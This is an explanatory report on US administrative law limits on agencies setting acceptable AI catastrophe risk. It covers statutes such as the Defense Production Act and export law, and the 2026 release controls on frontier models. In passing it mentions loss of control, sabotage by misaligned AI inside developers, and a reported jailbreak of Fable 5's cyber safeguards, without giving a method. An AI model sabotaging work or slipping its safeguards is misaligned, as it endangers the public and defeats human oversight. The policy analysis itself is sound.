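# US administrative law limits on agencies setting acceptable levels of AI catastrophe risk

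## What it means for an agency to fix an acceptable AI risk

Administrative law governs which powers US federal agencies hold, how they must use them, and when a court may undo the result. Some agencies use their powers to decide how much danger the public should accept. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that in aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), rather than individual companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. No agency does the same for AI. The companies that build the most capable systems decide for themselves how much risk to accept of catastrophes such as an engineered epidemic, an attack on critical infrastructure or a system that escapes human control. No federal statute expressly tells an agency to make that judgment. Whether an agency could do so under its existing powers depends mostly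 on rules that Congress and the courts set long before AI catastrophe was a concern.

### Where an agency's power comes from

An agency has only the powers that Congress gives it by statute, and anything it does beyond them is unlawful, even if it would protect the public. Congress often includes a power to make rules, because agencies have the expertise to fill in technical details that a statute leaves open, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2021). Lawyers call these legislative rules, and they bind the public and the courts as a statute would. A federal appeals court wrote in 1987 that an agency making such a rule "stands in the place of Congress and makes law". Because this is a lot of power for unelected officials, judges look closely for the statute that authorizes the rule.

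According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, most regulations need an existing statute to authorise them, and an agency can clarify a definition that Congress has enacted but generally cannot override it. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that Congress would have to pass new legislation before any agency could require government approval for AI models. They regard such approval as sound policy, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the obstacle.

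An agency with the power to set an acceptable risk must follow the procedures in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA). The agency first publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, giving the substance of the proposed rule and the legal authority for it. It then takes comments from anyone interested, typically for at least 30 days, and must respond to the significant ones. The final rule comes with a short statement of its basis and purpose, and generally takes effect no sooner than 30 days after publication. Departments under the President's direct control also send their significant drafts to a White House office for review, with an analysis of costs and benefits if the economic stakes are large. Some documents are exempt from notice and comment, including policy statements, which announce how an agency intends to use its discretion without binding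 anyone. An agency may also skip notice and comment where they would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Mark and Scher worry that the ordinary timetable is too slow for a technology that changes as fast as AI.

Anyone injured by the final rule can then challenge it in court. The U.S. Code directs the court to "hold unlawful and set aside" agency action on several grounds, including that the agency exceeded its statutory authority, violated a constitutional right, skipped a required procedure, or acted arbitrarily. In practice, acting arbitrarily means deciding unreasonably or not explaining the decision adequately. An agency that loses because its reasoning was weak can gather more evidence and try again, but more evidence will not help if Congress never gave it the power to issue the rule.

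### How developers draw the line now

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, includes only a model that outperforms all others that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. Both definitions shift as the technology advances, which suits researchers but makes it hard for a company to know in advance whether a rule covers it. Lawmakers have therefore relied on the amount of computation used in training, which a developer can estimate before it starts. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, for example, used a figure of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The Institute for Law & AI points out that this approach is weak because computation is a proxy for capability, which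 is itself a proxy for risk.

Most leading developers have published a safety framework, a policy on which risks would stop the training or release of a model or place conditions on it. Twelve companies had done so by late 2025, following the 2024 international AI summit in Seoul. These frameworks mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger safeguards, such as being able to help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. A risk tolerance, by contrast, is the highest probability of a stated harm that a decision-maker will accept. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give the example of a limit on how many percentage points an AI system may add to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. They think such tolerances, which they call risk thresholds, are more principled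 than capability thresholds because they address what people care about, but are harder to evaluate reliably. They advised companies to write down a tolerance, use it to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds when making decisions.

Companies have largely adopted the second half of that advice without the first. One current example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. For cyberattacks, biological and similar weapons, and loss of control, it sorts models into three tiers by what they can do. A model reaches the top cyber tier if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI tests each covered model against the tiers, considers its safeguards, and decides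 whether the remaining risk is "within acceptable levels". If it is not, OpenAI does not deploy the model until it has added further protections. The framework commits OpenAI to weighing the scale and probability of harm, leaving a safety margin, and documenting why it finds the risk acceptable. But the tiers don't specify a probability, and the 50-death threshold only defines which harms are serious enough to count. Neither shows whether OpenAI would release a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing such an incident, or a 1 in a million chance.

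Capability thresholds do affect what developers do. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026, after strong test results from an upcoming model called Astra, the company could not rule out that the model had "Critical" cyber capability. That is the top level in an older OpenAI framework, and its wording is nearly identical to that of the top cyber tier described above. OpenAI tightened its security controls and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. It could do this within days and without estimating the annual probability of a disaster, which is the main reason developers prefer to use capability thresholds. But outsiders cannot tell how much risk the company thought remained.

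The gap exists across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded all twelve frameworks against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. None expressed a tolerance as a combination of severity and probability or documented how it had arrived at one. xAI came closer than most, with a figure of more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse, but gave no probability. The grades cover what companies wrote down, and a company may well have unpublished estimates. Little had changed by September 2026, when *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) described developers' thresholds as largely qualitative or based on capabilities.

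Anthropic no longer sets a fixed limit on acceptable risk. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the company's policy set out the safeguards required to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, and the company committed to pausing if it could not put them in place. Under the current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company regularly publishes reports explaining whether it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks. The chief executive and one designated officer make the final determination, and the board must also approve if the case rests heavily on what competitors are doing. Anthropic says it made the change because total risk depends on every developer, so one company's restraint might only let less careful rivals take the lead. It adds that it would probably be best for third parties, possibly national regulators,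 to judge whether each developer's argument for safety is good enough.

### Four things an agency could do

A federal agency could take up that role in at least four ways, which differ greatly in how far they commit the government to a view of acceptable risk.

The most direct way for an agency to fix an acceptable risk is to set a numeric tolerance in a legislative rule that specifies a harm and the highest probability of it that the law will allow. The government then has a position, adopted in advance, that applies to every developer, and the government must defend the number.

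An agency could instead approve a developer's own risk tolerance. Each company would submit its safety framework, and the agency would accept it or send it back. This approach is not neutral, though it looks more modest because the company does the drafting.

When an agency approves a company's framework, it judges the risk the company proposes to leave in place to be acceptable. Today's frameworks mostly set capability thresholds, so the agency would be endorsing a risk tolerance that nobody had written down, and perhaps a different one for each company. California's SB 53 avoids this because the state enforces each company's framework without approving it. As Stelling and colleagues describe it, the law requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for violating it.

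Under a licensing scheme, the agency approves each AI model separately. Mark and Scher draw on the FAA, which certifies aircraft designs, the Food and Drug Administration, which reviews drugs in stages, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which issues separate permits to build and to operate a reactor. A licence commits the government to the view that a model is safe enough, but the agency need not say what level of safety is enough. It may have to before long, because Mark and Scher expect courts to give AI models some protection under the First Amendment, and a licensing scheme that restricts speech generally needs clear standards for approval and denial.

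Finally, an agency could publish advice that it considers any risk above a certain figure unacceptable and recommends that developers stay below it. Companies might well follow it, but they could legally ignore it. The agency could also drop its view later, so the advice would not legally commit the government to anything.

### The example rule

Suppose the Commerce Department, which was involved in the 2026 federal controls on model releases, adopts a rule that forbids the release of any frontier model whose estimated chance of causing a million or more US deaths exceeds 1 in 100,000 a year. This rule, which is invented along with its numbers, is a numeric tolerance in its simplest form.

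A model right at the limit, with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing a million deaths, would account for ten expected deaths a year, or more if the catastrophe would kill more than a million people. An opponent of the rule would point out that this is a small number compared with the deaths from ordinary hazards. A supporter would reply that an average poorly describes an event that either does not happen or kills a million people at once. The limit also applies to each model separately, so the rule would not limit the total risk. Twenty models at the limit, if their risks were independent, would together carry about a 1 in 5,000 chance of catastrophe each year.

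The rule would also miss some of the danger because it covers only release. Anthropic expects the risk of sabotage by a misaligned AI system to arise first, in the near term, mainly inside AI companies that use their own models extensively. The rule's biggest weakness is probably its reliance on an "estimated" risk. Ziosi and colleagues note that for loss of control there is no relevant historical record to work from. A developer could estimate the risk at 1 in a million and Commerce at 1 in 10,000, and neither could show that the other was wrong.

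The rule would have to pass several legal tests. Commerce must find a statute that gives it power over the release of models. Under the major questions doctrine, Congress must have granted that power clearly if it has vast economic and political significance. Judges will interpret the statute for themselves, because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference, the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The statute must also satisfy the nondelegation doctrine, which bars Congress from giving away its legislative power and requires it to supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. Commerce may also have to prove that the risk is significant. The Supreme Court struck down a workplace limit on benzene in 1980 because the agency had not made that finding. Commerce must explain why it chose 1 in 100,000 over some other figure, and weigh the rule's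 costs and benefits under Circular A-4, the White House budget office's instructions for doing so. It has to use notice and comment, since a policy statement cannot forbid anything. The rule would then face a lawsuit. The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) explains that plaintiffs often fail at the outset because they cannot show the concrete injury that federal courts demand. A company that cannot sell its newest model would have little trouble showing one.

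## Finding a statute that grants the power

No federal statute tells an agency to set an acceptable level of AI risk, so Commerce's lawyers would have to search older laws for words broad enough to support the example rule. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) looked for existing powers that would let the government track and license advanced chips and the training and release of models. They deliberately included some powers that were unlikely to suffice. They thought a full licensing system would almost certainly need new legislation, though parts of one might rest on existing powers. They were writing in July 2024, when President Biden's executive order on AI was still in force.

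### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA), passed for the Korean War, lets the President direct private industry in the interest of "national defense". Presidents have delegated many of its powers to agencies, including Commerce. The definition of national defense now includes homeland security, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Guarding against a model that could help someone shut down the power grid plausibly fits that definition, but it is harder to determine what the Act lets the government do about such a model.

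Section 705 lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" when it is necessary or appropriate for administering the Act. Commerce has mostly used this power to survey industries that matter to the military. President Biden went further in Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, which directed Commerce to require ongoing reports from developers of the most capable models. The reports were to cover training runs, security, who held the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. Commerce said it had begun requiring reports by late January 2024. That September it proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly for companies training models above the order's computing threshold.

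Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some technology lobbyists doubted that the reporting requirement was lawful, arguing that the Act is about production rather than restriction and that AI was not a national emergency. Bullock and colleagues found both arguments legally dubious, and they were probably right, because a duty to report does not restrict what companies do and section 705 does not require an emergency. They were more troubled that Commerce's earlier surveys were one-time, whereas the AI reports would continue indefinitely, and that in 1992 President George H. W. Bush had objected to using section 705 in peacetime even to collect industrial data. No company had sued by July 2024. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, before Commerce had issued a final rule, so no court settled the question. The rescission did not change section 705, and a later President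 could use it the same way.

For the example rule, the government could use section 705 to require a developer to hand over its estimate of the chance of a million deaths and the test results behind it. The government could not use that section to stop the developer from releasing the model if the estimate was 1 in 1,000.

Title I of the Act does let the President compel companies to accept government orders and fill them before any others. The President may also "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions seem necessary or appropriate for national defense. Bullock and colleagues describe how Commerce might use these powers to create a partial licensing system. It could allocate scarce AI chips only to companies that met its safety requirements, or order a company that fell short to put other work ahead of a dangerous model. A limit on catastrophic risk could be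 one of the requirements. They think such a system is unlikely because it would be a more aggressive use of Title I than any before it.

Past practice gives Commerce little help. During the Korean War, the government rationed aluminum and copper between military and civilian production. Bullock and colleagues believed that nobody had used the allocation power since the Cold War, but Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, counts the redirection of medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic as a later use. In both examples, the government moved scarce goods to where it needed them most. According to the Congressional Research Service, the President must find that a material is scarce and essential to national defense before using Title I. Commerce might be able to justify that finding for chips, but it would struggle to do so for a finished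 model, which a developer can copy at almost no cost and which Commerce would be keeping off the market because it is dangerous.

In February 2026 the government did threaten to use the Act on an AI developer, but to remove restrictions rather than impose them. According to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Friday deadline to accept its terms. Anthropic was refusing to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein thought the wording of Title I arguably favored the Pentagon if it only wanted the same model on different contract terms. He thought it would be harder to defend forcing Anthropic to retrain the model, or any other demand far removed from priority access to an existing product. By that reasoning the example rule is even harder to defend than either demand, since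 the Pentagon at least wanted a company to supply something.

Section 708 is less coercive. It lets the President bring companies together to make "voluntary agreements and plans of action" for national defense, and a company that follows an agreement the President has approved gets a defense against antitrust suits. During the pandemic, the Federal Emergency Management Agency made agreements with medical suppliers to coordinate information sharing. Bullock and colleagues suggest that AI developers could agree on shared safety standards, or on a pace for increasing the size of their training runs. Developers could presumably also agree on a risk tolerance, which the President would approve as part of the agreement. The government would then come fairly close to endorsing a level of risk that developers chose themselves, though a company that disliked that level could stay out.

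Most of these powers will expire on December 11, 2026, unless Congress renews them. Most of the Act lapsed in October and November 2025 before Congress revived it and later extended it again. Congress set the current expiry date in a short-term spending bill that the President signed on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). Section 708 has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). In April 2026, a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would renew the rest until 2031. But the bill would let the President use Title I only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency, which would make it a worse basis for a permanent limit on AI risk.

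### Emergency powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is more strongly worded. In an emergency, the President may "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" transactions that involve a foreign country or national, but the threat must come wholly or substantially from outside the United States. Presidents have mostly used the Act for economic sanctions. Executive Order 14110 relied on it for a second reporting duty. Cloud-computing companies would have to verify their foreign customers and report any transaction that might let one of them train a model useful for cyberattacks. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to implement this duty. The rule caused much less controversy than the duty on developers, probably because it fit the Act's foreign focus.

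Bullock and colleagues thought the President might go further and make sales of AI services abroad conditional on a safety evaluation. A risk tolerance could then serve as the pass mark. But a US developer could sell the same model to Americans, and would argue that a danger created in the United States does not originate abroad. Congress also exempted "information" and "informational materials" from IEEPA, and it is unclear whether that exemption covers model weights. The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling against President Trump's emergency tariffs makes any broad reading of IEEPA even riskier.

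An odder candidate is section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934, which lets the President, during a war or national emergency, close or take over certain devices that emit radio waves. The wording might be broad enough to cover data centers. But no President has ever used it, and switching off a data center is very different from setting a standard that models must meet.

### Laws that already regulate danger

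Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. The FTC has used this ban to build something like a national data security policy through individual cases. Most of the companies it accused settled, agreeing to adopt better practices and accept outside audits, and a few had to delete models they had developed with illegally collected data. Bullock and colleagues suggest that the FTC could treat careless AI development in the same way. If the courts agreed, the agency could impose something resembling a licensing system, one developer at a time.

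The word "likely" is an obstacle to a rule about rare catastrophes, because a disaster at the example rule's limit is very unlikely in the ordinary sense. In 2016 a federal appeals court temporarily blocked an FTC data security order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, partly because the court did not think "likely" could cover something with a low likelihood. The FTC could reply that so large a harm makes even a small chance of it a substantial injury. It would still have to weigh the benefits of each company's conduct, which makes it hard to use section 5 to set a single risk limit for the whole industry. The FTC has clearer authority to collect information. Section 6(b) of the same Act lets it demand confidential business records for industry studies without accusing anyone of wrongdoing.

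The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 is a better match for a numeric limit. It covers standards "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment and places of employment", and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has used it to set exposure limits for substances such as benzene. But the Act protects people at work, and most of the million dead in the example rule would not be the developer's employees or killed on the job. In 2022 the Supreme Court blocked OSHA's COVID-19 vaccine-or-test requirement for large employers because Congress had given the agency power over workplace hazards, not over public health in general. OSHA could perhaps regulate how AI companies protect their own staff from a dangerous model, but it would have great difficulty extending that to the model's release.

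The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 has the most suitable standard. Before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses a reactor, it must find that the plant will provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". Congress thus let an agency decide how safe a dangerous technology must be before it goes into use. Commerce would need almost exactly that power, but the Act grants it only for nuclear materials and facilities. Bullock and colleagues place the Act among their less promising authorities. The Act might help with a model that could produce nuclear weapon designs, because its secrecy rules cover such information from the moment anyone creates it. Mark and Scher treat those rules as a precedent for classifying AI research. That precedent is a reason for Congress to write a similar law, but it does little for an agency that has to work with the present one.

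### Contracts and grants

The government could also set AI safety requirements through its purchasing. The Procurement Act lets the President "prescribe policies and directives" for an economical and efficient system of federal purchasing, and courts have generally required only a reasonably close connection between an order and that purpose. Bullock and colleagues thought an order adding safety conditions to all AI-related federal contracts would probably survive a court challenge. These conditions could set a risk tolerance or require approval, and could go as far as forbidding a contractor to publish any sufficiently advanced model until reviewers had found it safe. Conditions on grants are more doubtful, because the Constitution gives the spending power to Congress.

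They may have been a little overconfident about contracts. In 2022 and early 2023, federal appeals courts had already refused to let President Biden use the Procurement Act to require COVID-19 vaccination for contractors' employees, because they did not believe Congress had granted so broad a power in a law about purchasing. A clause that governs what a contractor sells to the general public is open to the same objection. A clause that covers only the models the government itself buys would be legally safer but would do much less to prevent a catastrophe.

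Developers can also escape such conditions by giving up federal business, and an administration can instead use its purchasing power to press for fewer restrictions. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Lawfare reported that when Anthropic held out, the administration apparently dropped its threat to use the Defense Production Act, labeled the company a supply-chain risk and banned its products across the government. Lawfare argued that the designation went beyond what the statute allowed.

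### The legal surveys and the events of 2026

In September 2025 Mark and Scher argued more firmly than Bullock and colleagues that a new law is needed, citing the major questions doctrine and other rules of administrative law. They allow that emergency powers might let the government restrict dangerous AI in a true emergency, but an approval system is supposed to act long before one. The two papers differ mostly in their aims. Bullock and colleagues wanted parts of a system that the government could use at once, even if those parts never formed a whole, while Mark and Scher wanted a complete system that would survive a lawsuit.

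In practice, the government has since gone further than either paper suggests. The Center for American Progress argues that President Trump has taken control of the release of frontier models through what amounts to a licensing system, without explicit authority from Congress. The written policy is milder, since Executive Order 14409 broadly continues an approach based on voluntary evaluations and agencies' existing powers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. When Commerce did use compulsion in 2026, it relied on export controls rather than any of the laws above.

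The lawyers may still have read the statutes correctly. An executive order cannot create a power that Congress has withheld, and a company may obey a doubtful demand because it would rather not fight the government. Rozenshtein makes this point about the Pentagon's threat to Anthropic, which only had to be credible enough to change the company's behavior. What a court would uphold is therefore a poor guide to what officials can obtain by asking. Legal authority matters more for the example rule than for a quiet request to delay one model, because Commerce would have to publish the rule, justify it and defend it in court.

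### The closest fit

Title I of the DPA is probably Commerce's best choice among these statutes for the example rule, though all of them are weak. Unlike IEEPA, it applies to American companies selling to American customers, and it covers nearly every kind of service, which the Atomic Energy Act does not. It also lets the President attach conditions. Commerce would have to argue that forbidding a release is a way of allocating AI services, and that a maximum probability of disaster is a permissible condition.

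The text offers very little support for that argument. Title I has no provision for keeping dangerous products off the market or for approving products before they go on sale. It permits allocations that are "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", a standard that does not help anyone choose between a limit of 1 in 100,000 and one of 1 in 1,000. A judge could readily accept that the President may ration chips in a crisis and still find that nothing in the Act lets Commerce set an acceptable probability of a million deaths.

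## The 2026 release controls and their legal basis

In 2026 the executive branch decided when the public could use three frontier models. It relied on export controls for two of them, and a request was enough for the third. Export controls exist to keep sensitive goods and know-how away from foreign adversaries.

### From a voluntary order to a shutdown

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design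 a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, whom officials would help choose. Under its terms, the section of the order containing these provisions did not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 9. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report in News Times (2026). The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way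 to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Amazon researchers had reportedly found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. Rozenshtein (2026) sets out both sides' accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak made something like a cyber weapon available and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives supported Anthropic in an open letter.

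Commerce lifted the controls in two steps. On June 26 it let Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of trusted organizations use Mythos 5 again, but it kept the restriction on Fable 5. On June 30 it lifted the remaining controls, and customers could use both models again by July 1. In return, Anthropic had promised to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards for current and future releases. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick gave no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

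OpenAI had been planning an open launch of its new model, GPT-5.6. On June 26, at the government's request, it instead gave the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The administration cleared OpenAI for a broad launch on July 8, according to an Axios report cited in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

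### The framework nobody can read

The White House announced in early August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), it did not plan to publish the document and would share the details only with participating companies. Without the text, it is difficult to assess whether the framework is legally a rule.

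Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, used the Freedom of Information Act to ask four agencies for the text of the AI testing framework, the participants, the terms of participation and the legal authority behind the program, according to its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026). It sued on September 1. Two weeks later the government had handed over 132 pages, which Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found to reveal very little. In October it was unclear which models the framework covered, as Conner (2026) complained in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*. In early November the administration declined to produce key documents, despite an agreement with the group in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The text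 still appears to be secret in early December.

### How export law works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations. In the simplest case, exporting means sending or taking an item out of the country. If Anthropic emailed the weights of Fable 5 to an office in London, it would be exporting them.

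The regulations also cover some transfers that never cross a border. When a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. If an engineer in San Francisco on a work visa worked directly with the weights of a controlled model, the employer would probably be making a deemed export.

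But there must be a release, meaning that the technology itself becomes known to the foreign person. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Anthropic letter, quotes a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that "potential access" is not enough because it does not reveal the underlying technology.

BIS normally publishes its controls, but it can move faster by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which privately tells the company that it now needs a license for certain transactions. BIS does not have to take public comments first. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that these letters also do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment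 to particular customers in China. As Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* observes, the Anthropic letter was unprecedented in breadth because it applied to every foreign national in the world.

### What Lutnick's two provisions allow

Lutnick cited one regulation and one section of ECRA. The regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, lets BIS require a license for specific exports when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), thinks the models' reported offensive abilities gave this fear some factual basis. But Lutnick cut off every foreigner, including those, such as a hospital in Norway, that are not part of any such service. Mayer Brown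 calls a worldwide license requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

The government could reply that the regulation covers diversion as well as direct use, and that a spy can open an account under a false name in any country. That would be a good reason to make Anthropic verify its customers' identities, but a much weaker reason to cut off customers whom nobody suspects. If that reason were enough, BIS could use a rule about a few countries' spies to ban almost anything those spies might want worldwide.

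The ECRA section, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), suits the letter better because it is not limited to military intelligence. It lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a model that can find unknown software flaws is a plausible example. The difficulty is procedural. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, two House Democrats and two House Republicans asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process they believed § 4817 required before the models could be identified as an emerging technology. Kessler later testified that there had been no interagency review and none was necessary.

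Commerce's best answer is probably that an interim control would be useless if it had to wait for a long process. A court might accept that argument for a control lasting a few weeks. It would be less likely to accept it for the control that Lutnick imposed "until further notice", which could have lasted for years without anyone outside Commerce having a say.

Both provisions also assume that export law covers an AI model. Mayer Brown notes that the statute defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick never identified that item. The Biden administration had added model weights to the control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration abandoned the rule that May. Keeping the rule would have given Commerce a much simpler case, at least for the weights.

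### Whether using a model is a release

Rozenshtein considers the weights the clearest fit for export law, but they stay on Anthropic's servers, and customers receive only answers to their questions. A control on the weights alone would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including researchers the company needed to fix the flaw.

The Harvard Law Review essay argues that answering a customer's question is not a release, because the customer never sees the weights, architecture or source code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took a similar view of ordinary cloud software, concluding that remote use is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website in June 2026. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to remote access. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both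 treat the bill as a sign that lawmakers thought existing law was inadequate. The bill is weaker evidence than the opinions, since Congress sometimes legislates only to remove doubt.

The government could reply by pointing to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic has warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extract its models' abilities this way, so it can hardly deny that access sometimes transfers part of what makes a model valuable.

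The Harvard Law Review essay argues, by comparison with conventional software, that the possibility of distillation should not turn model access into a release. Programmers write source code, which people can read, while computers run object code, which people mostly cannot. An engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. The comparison supports the argument only for foreigners inside the United States, because sending object code abroad is an ordinary export. Still, distillation takes an enormous number of queries, so Commerce could have restricted bulk use without stopping a Canadian lawyer from asking a model about a contract.

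Rozenshtein suggests a more promising theory, that some of the model's answers are themselves controlled technology. Export law already covers certain equipment and software for conducting cyberattacks. If an answer contains information necessary to develop or use such a tool, it arguably falls within the definition of controlled technology. The government could then easily prove a release, because the user receives the answer.

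This theory addresses the actual danger, but it does not match Lutnick's order, which restricted the models as a whole even though most of their output has nothing to do with cyberattacks. Rozenshtein accepts that a blanket ban would need a preventive justification, namely that Anthropic's filters were too weak to block dangerous answers. Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the filters were that weak.

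Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The Harvard Law Review essay, whose author could read the letter, calls the directive's backing "novel and uncertain". The essay's view is probably more accurate, because the theory that helps the government most depends on dangerous outputs, which Lutnick did not mention. A narrower control might do better. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish technical parameters in a holding category for newly controlled items, so every developer would know which models worried the government.

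### Legion's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a litigation-technology company with employees in Canada, built its product on Fable 5. On June 23 it sued in federal court in Washington (*Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*), saying it had a contractual right to use the model, which was "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under ECRA and IEEPA, and that cloud access to a model is not a release. It also relied on IEEPA's exemption for informational materials. It asked the judge to vacate the order and signaled that it would seek an injunction.

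Commerce withdrew the order a week later, and no court seems to have ruled on Legion's claims by early December, so it remains unsettled whether a foreigner who uses a hosted model receives an export. The withdrawal allowed the government to argue that the case was moot, although Legion could answer that Lutnick had reserved the right to do the same thing again. ECRA's exemption from much of the APA would have been another obstacle for Legion. In September, in a declaration that Protect Democracy (2026) filed in its own lawsuit, Legion complained that the government could still suspend a model Legion relied on with almost no notice, under criteria Legion could not read.

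### Speed, secrecy and licensing

Kessler defended the June letter as the product of the government's "own independent assessments" of frontier models. He said the technical analysis came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce's AI testing unit. The case for speed is fairly strong. Fable 5 was already in public use when officials learned of the jailbreak, and a rule that took months to write would have come too late to stop people from exploiting the flaw.

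There is also a reasonable case for keeping the NSA's tests secret. If the agency published the hacking tasks that worry it most, attackers would learn what to try, and developers might train their models to score just below the threshold. But these risks do not justify hiding which law the government is relying on, or what a company agrees to when it takes part.

The Center for American Progress bases its charge of unauthorized licensing on the steps taken together rather than on any one of them. Its best example is GPT-5.6, which OpenAI held back when officials asked and launched broadly once they approved. OpenAI was under no published order, but Commerce had acted against Anthropic two weeks before. Kessler made the threat nearly explicit when he told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools" at its disposal if they do not follow the voluntary path.

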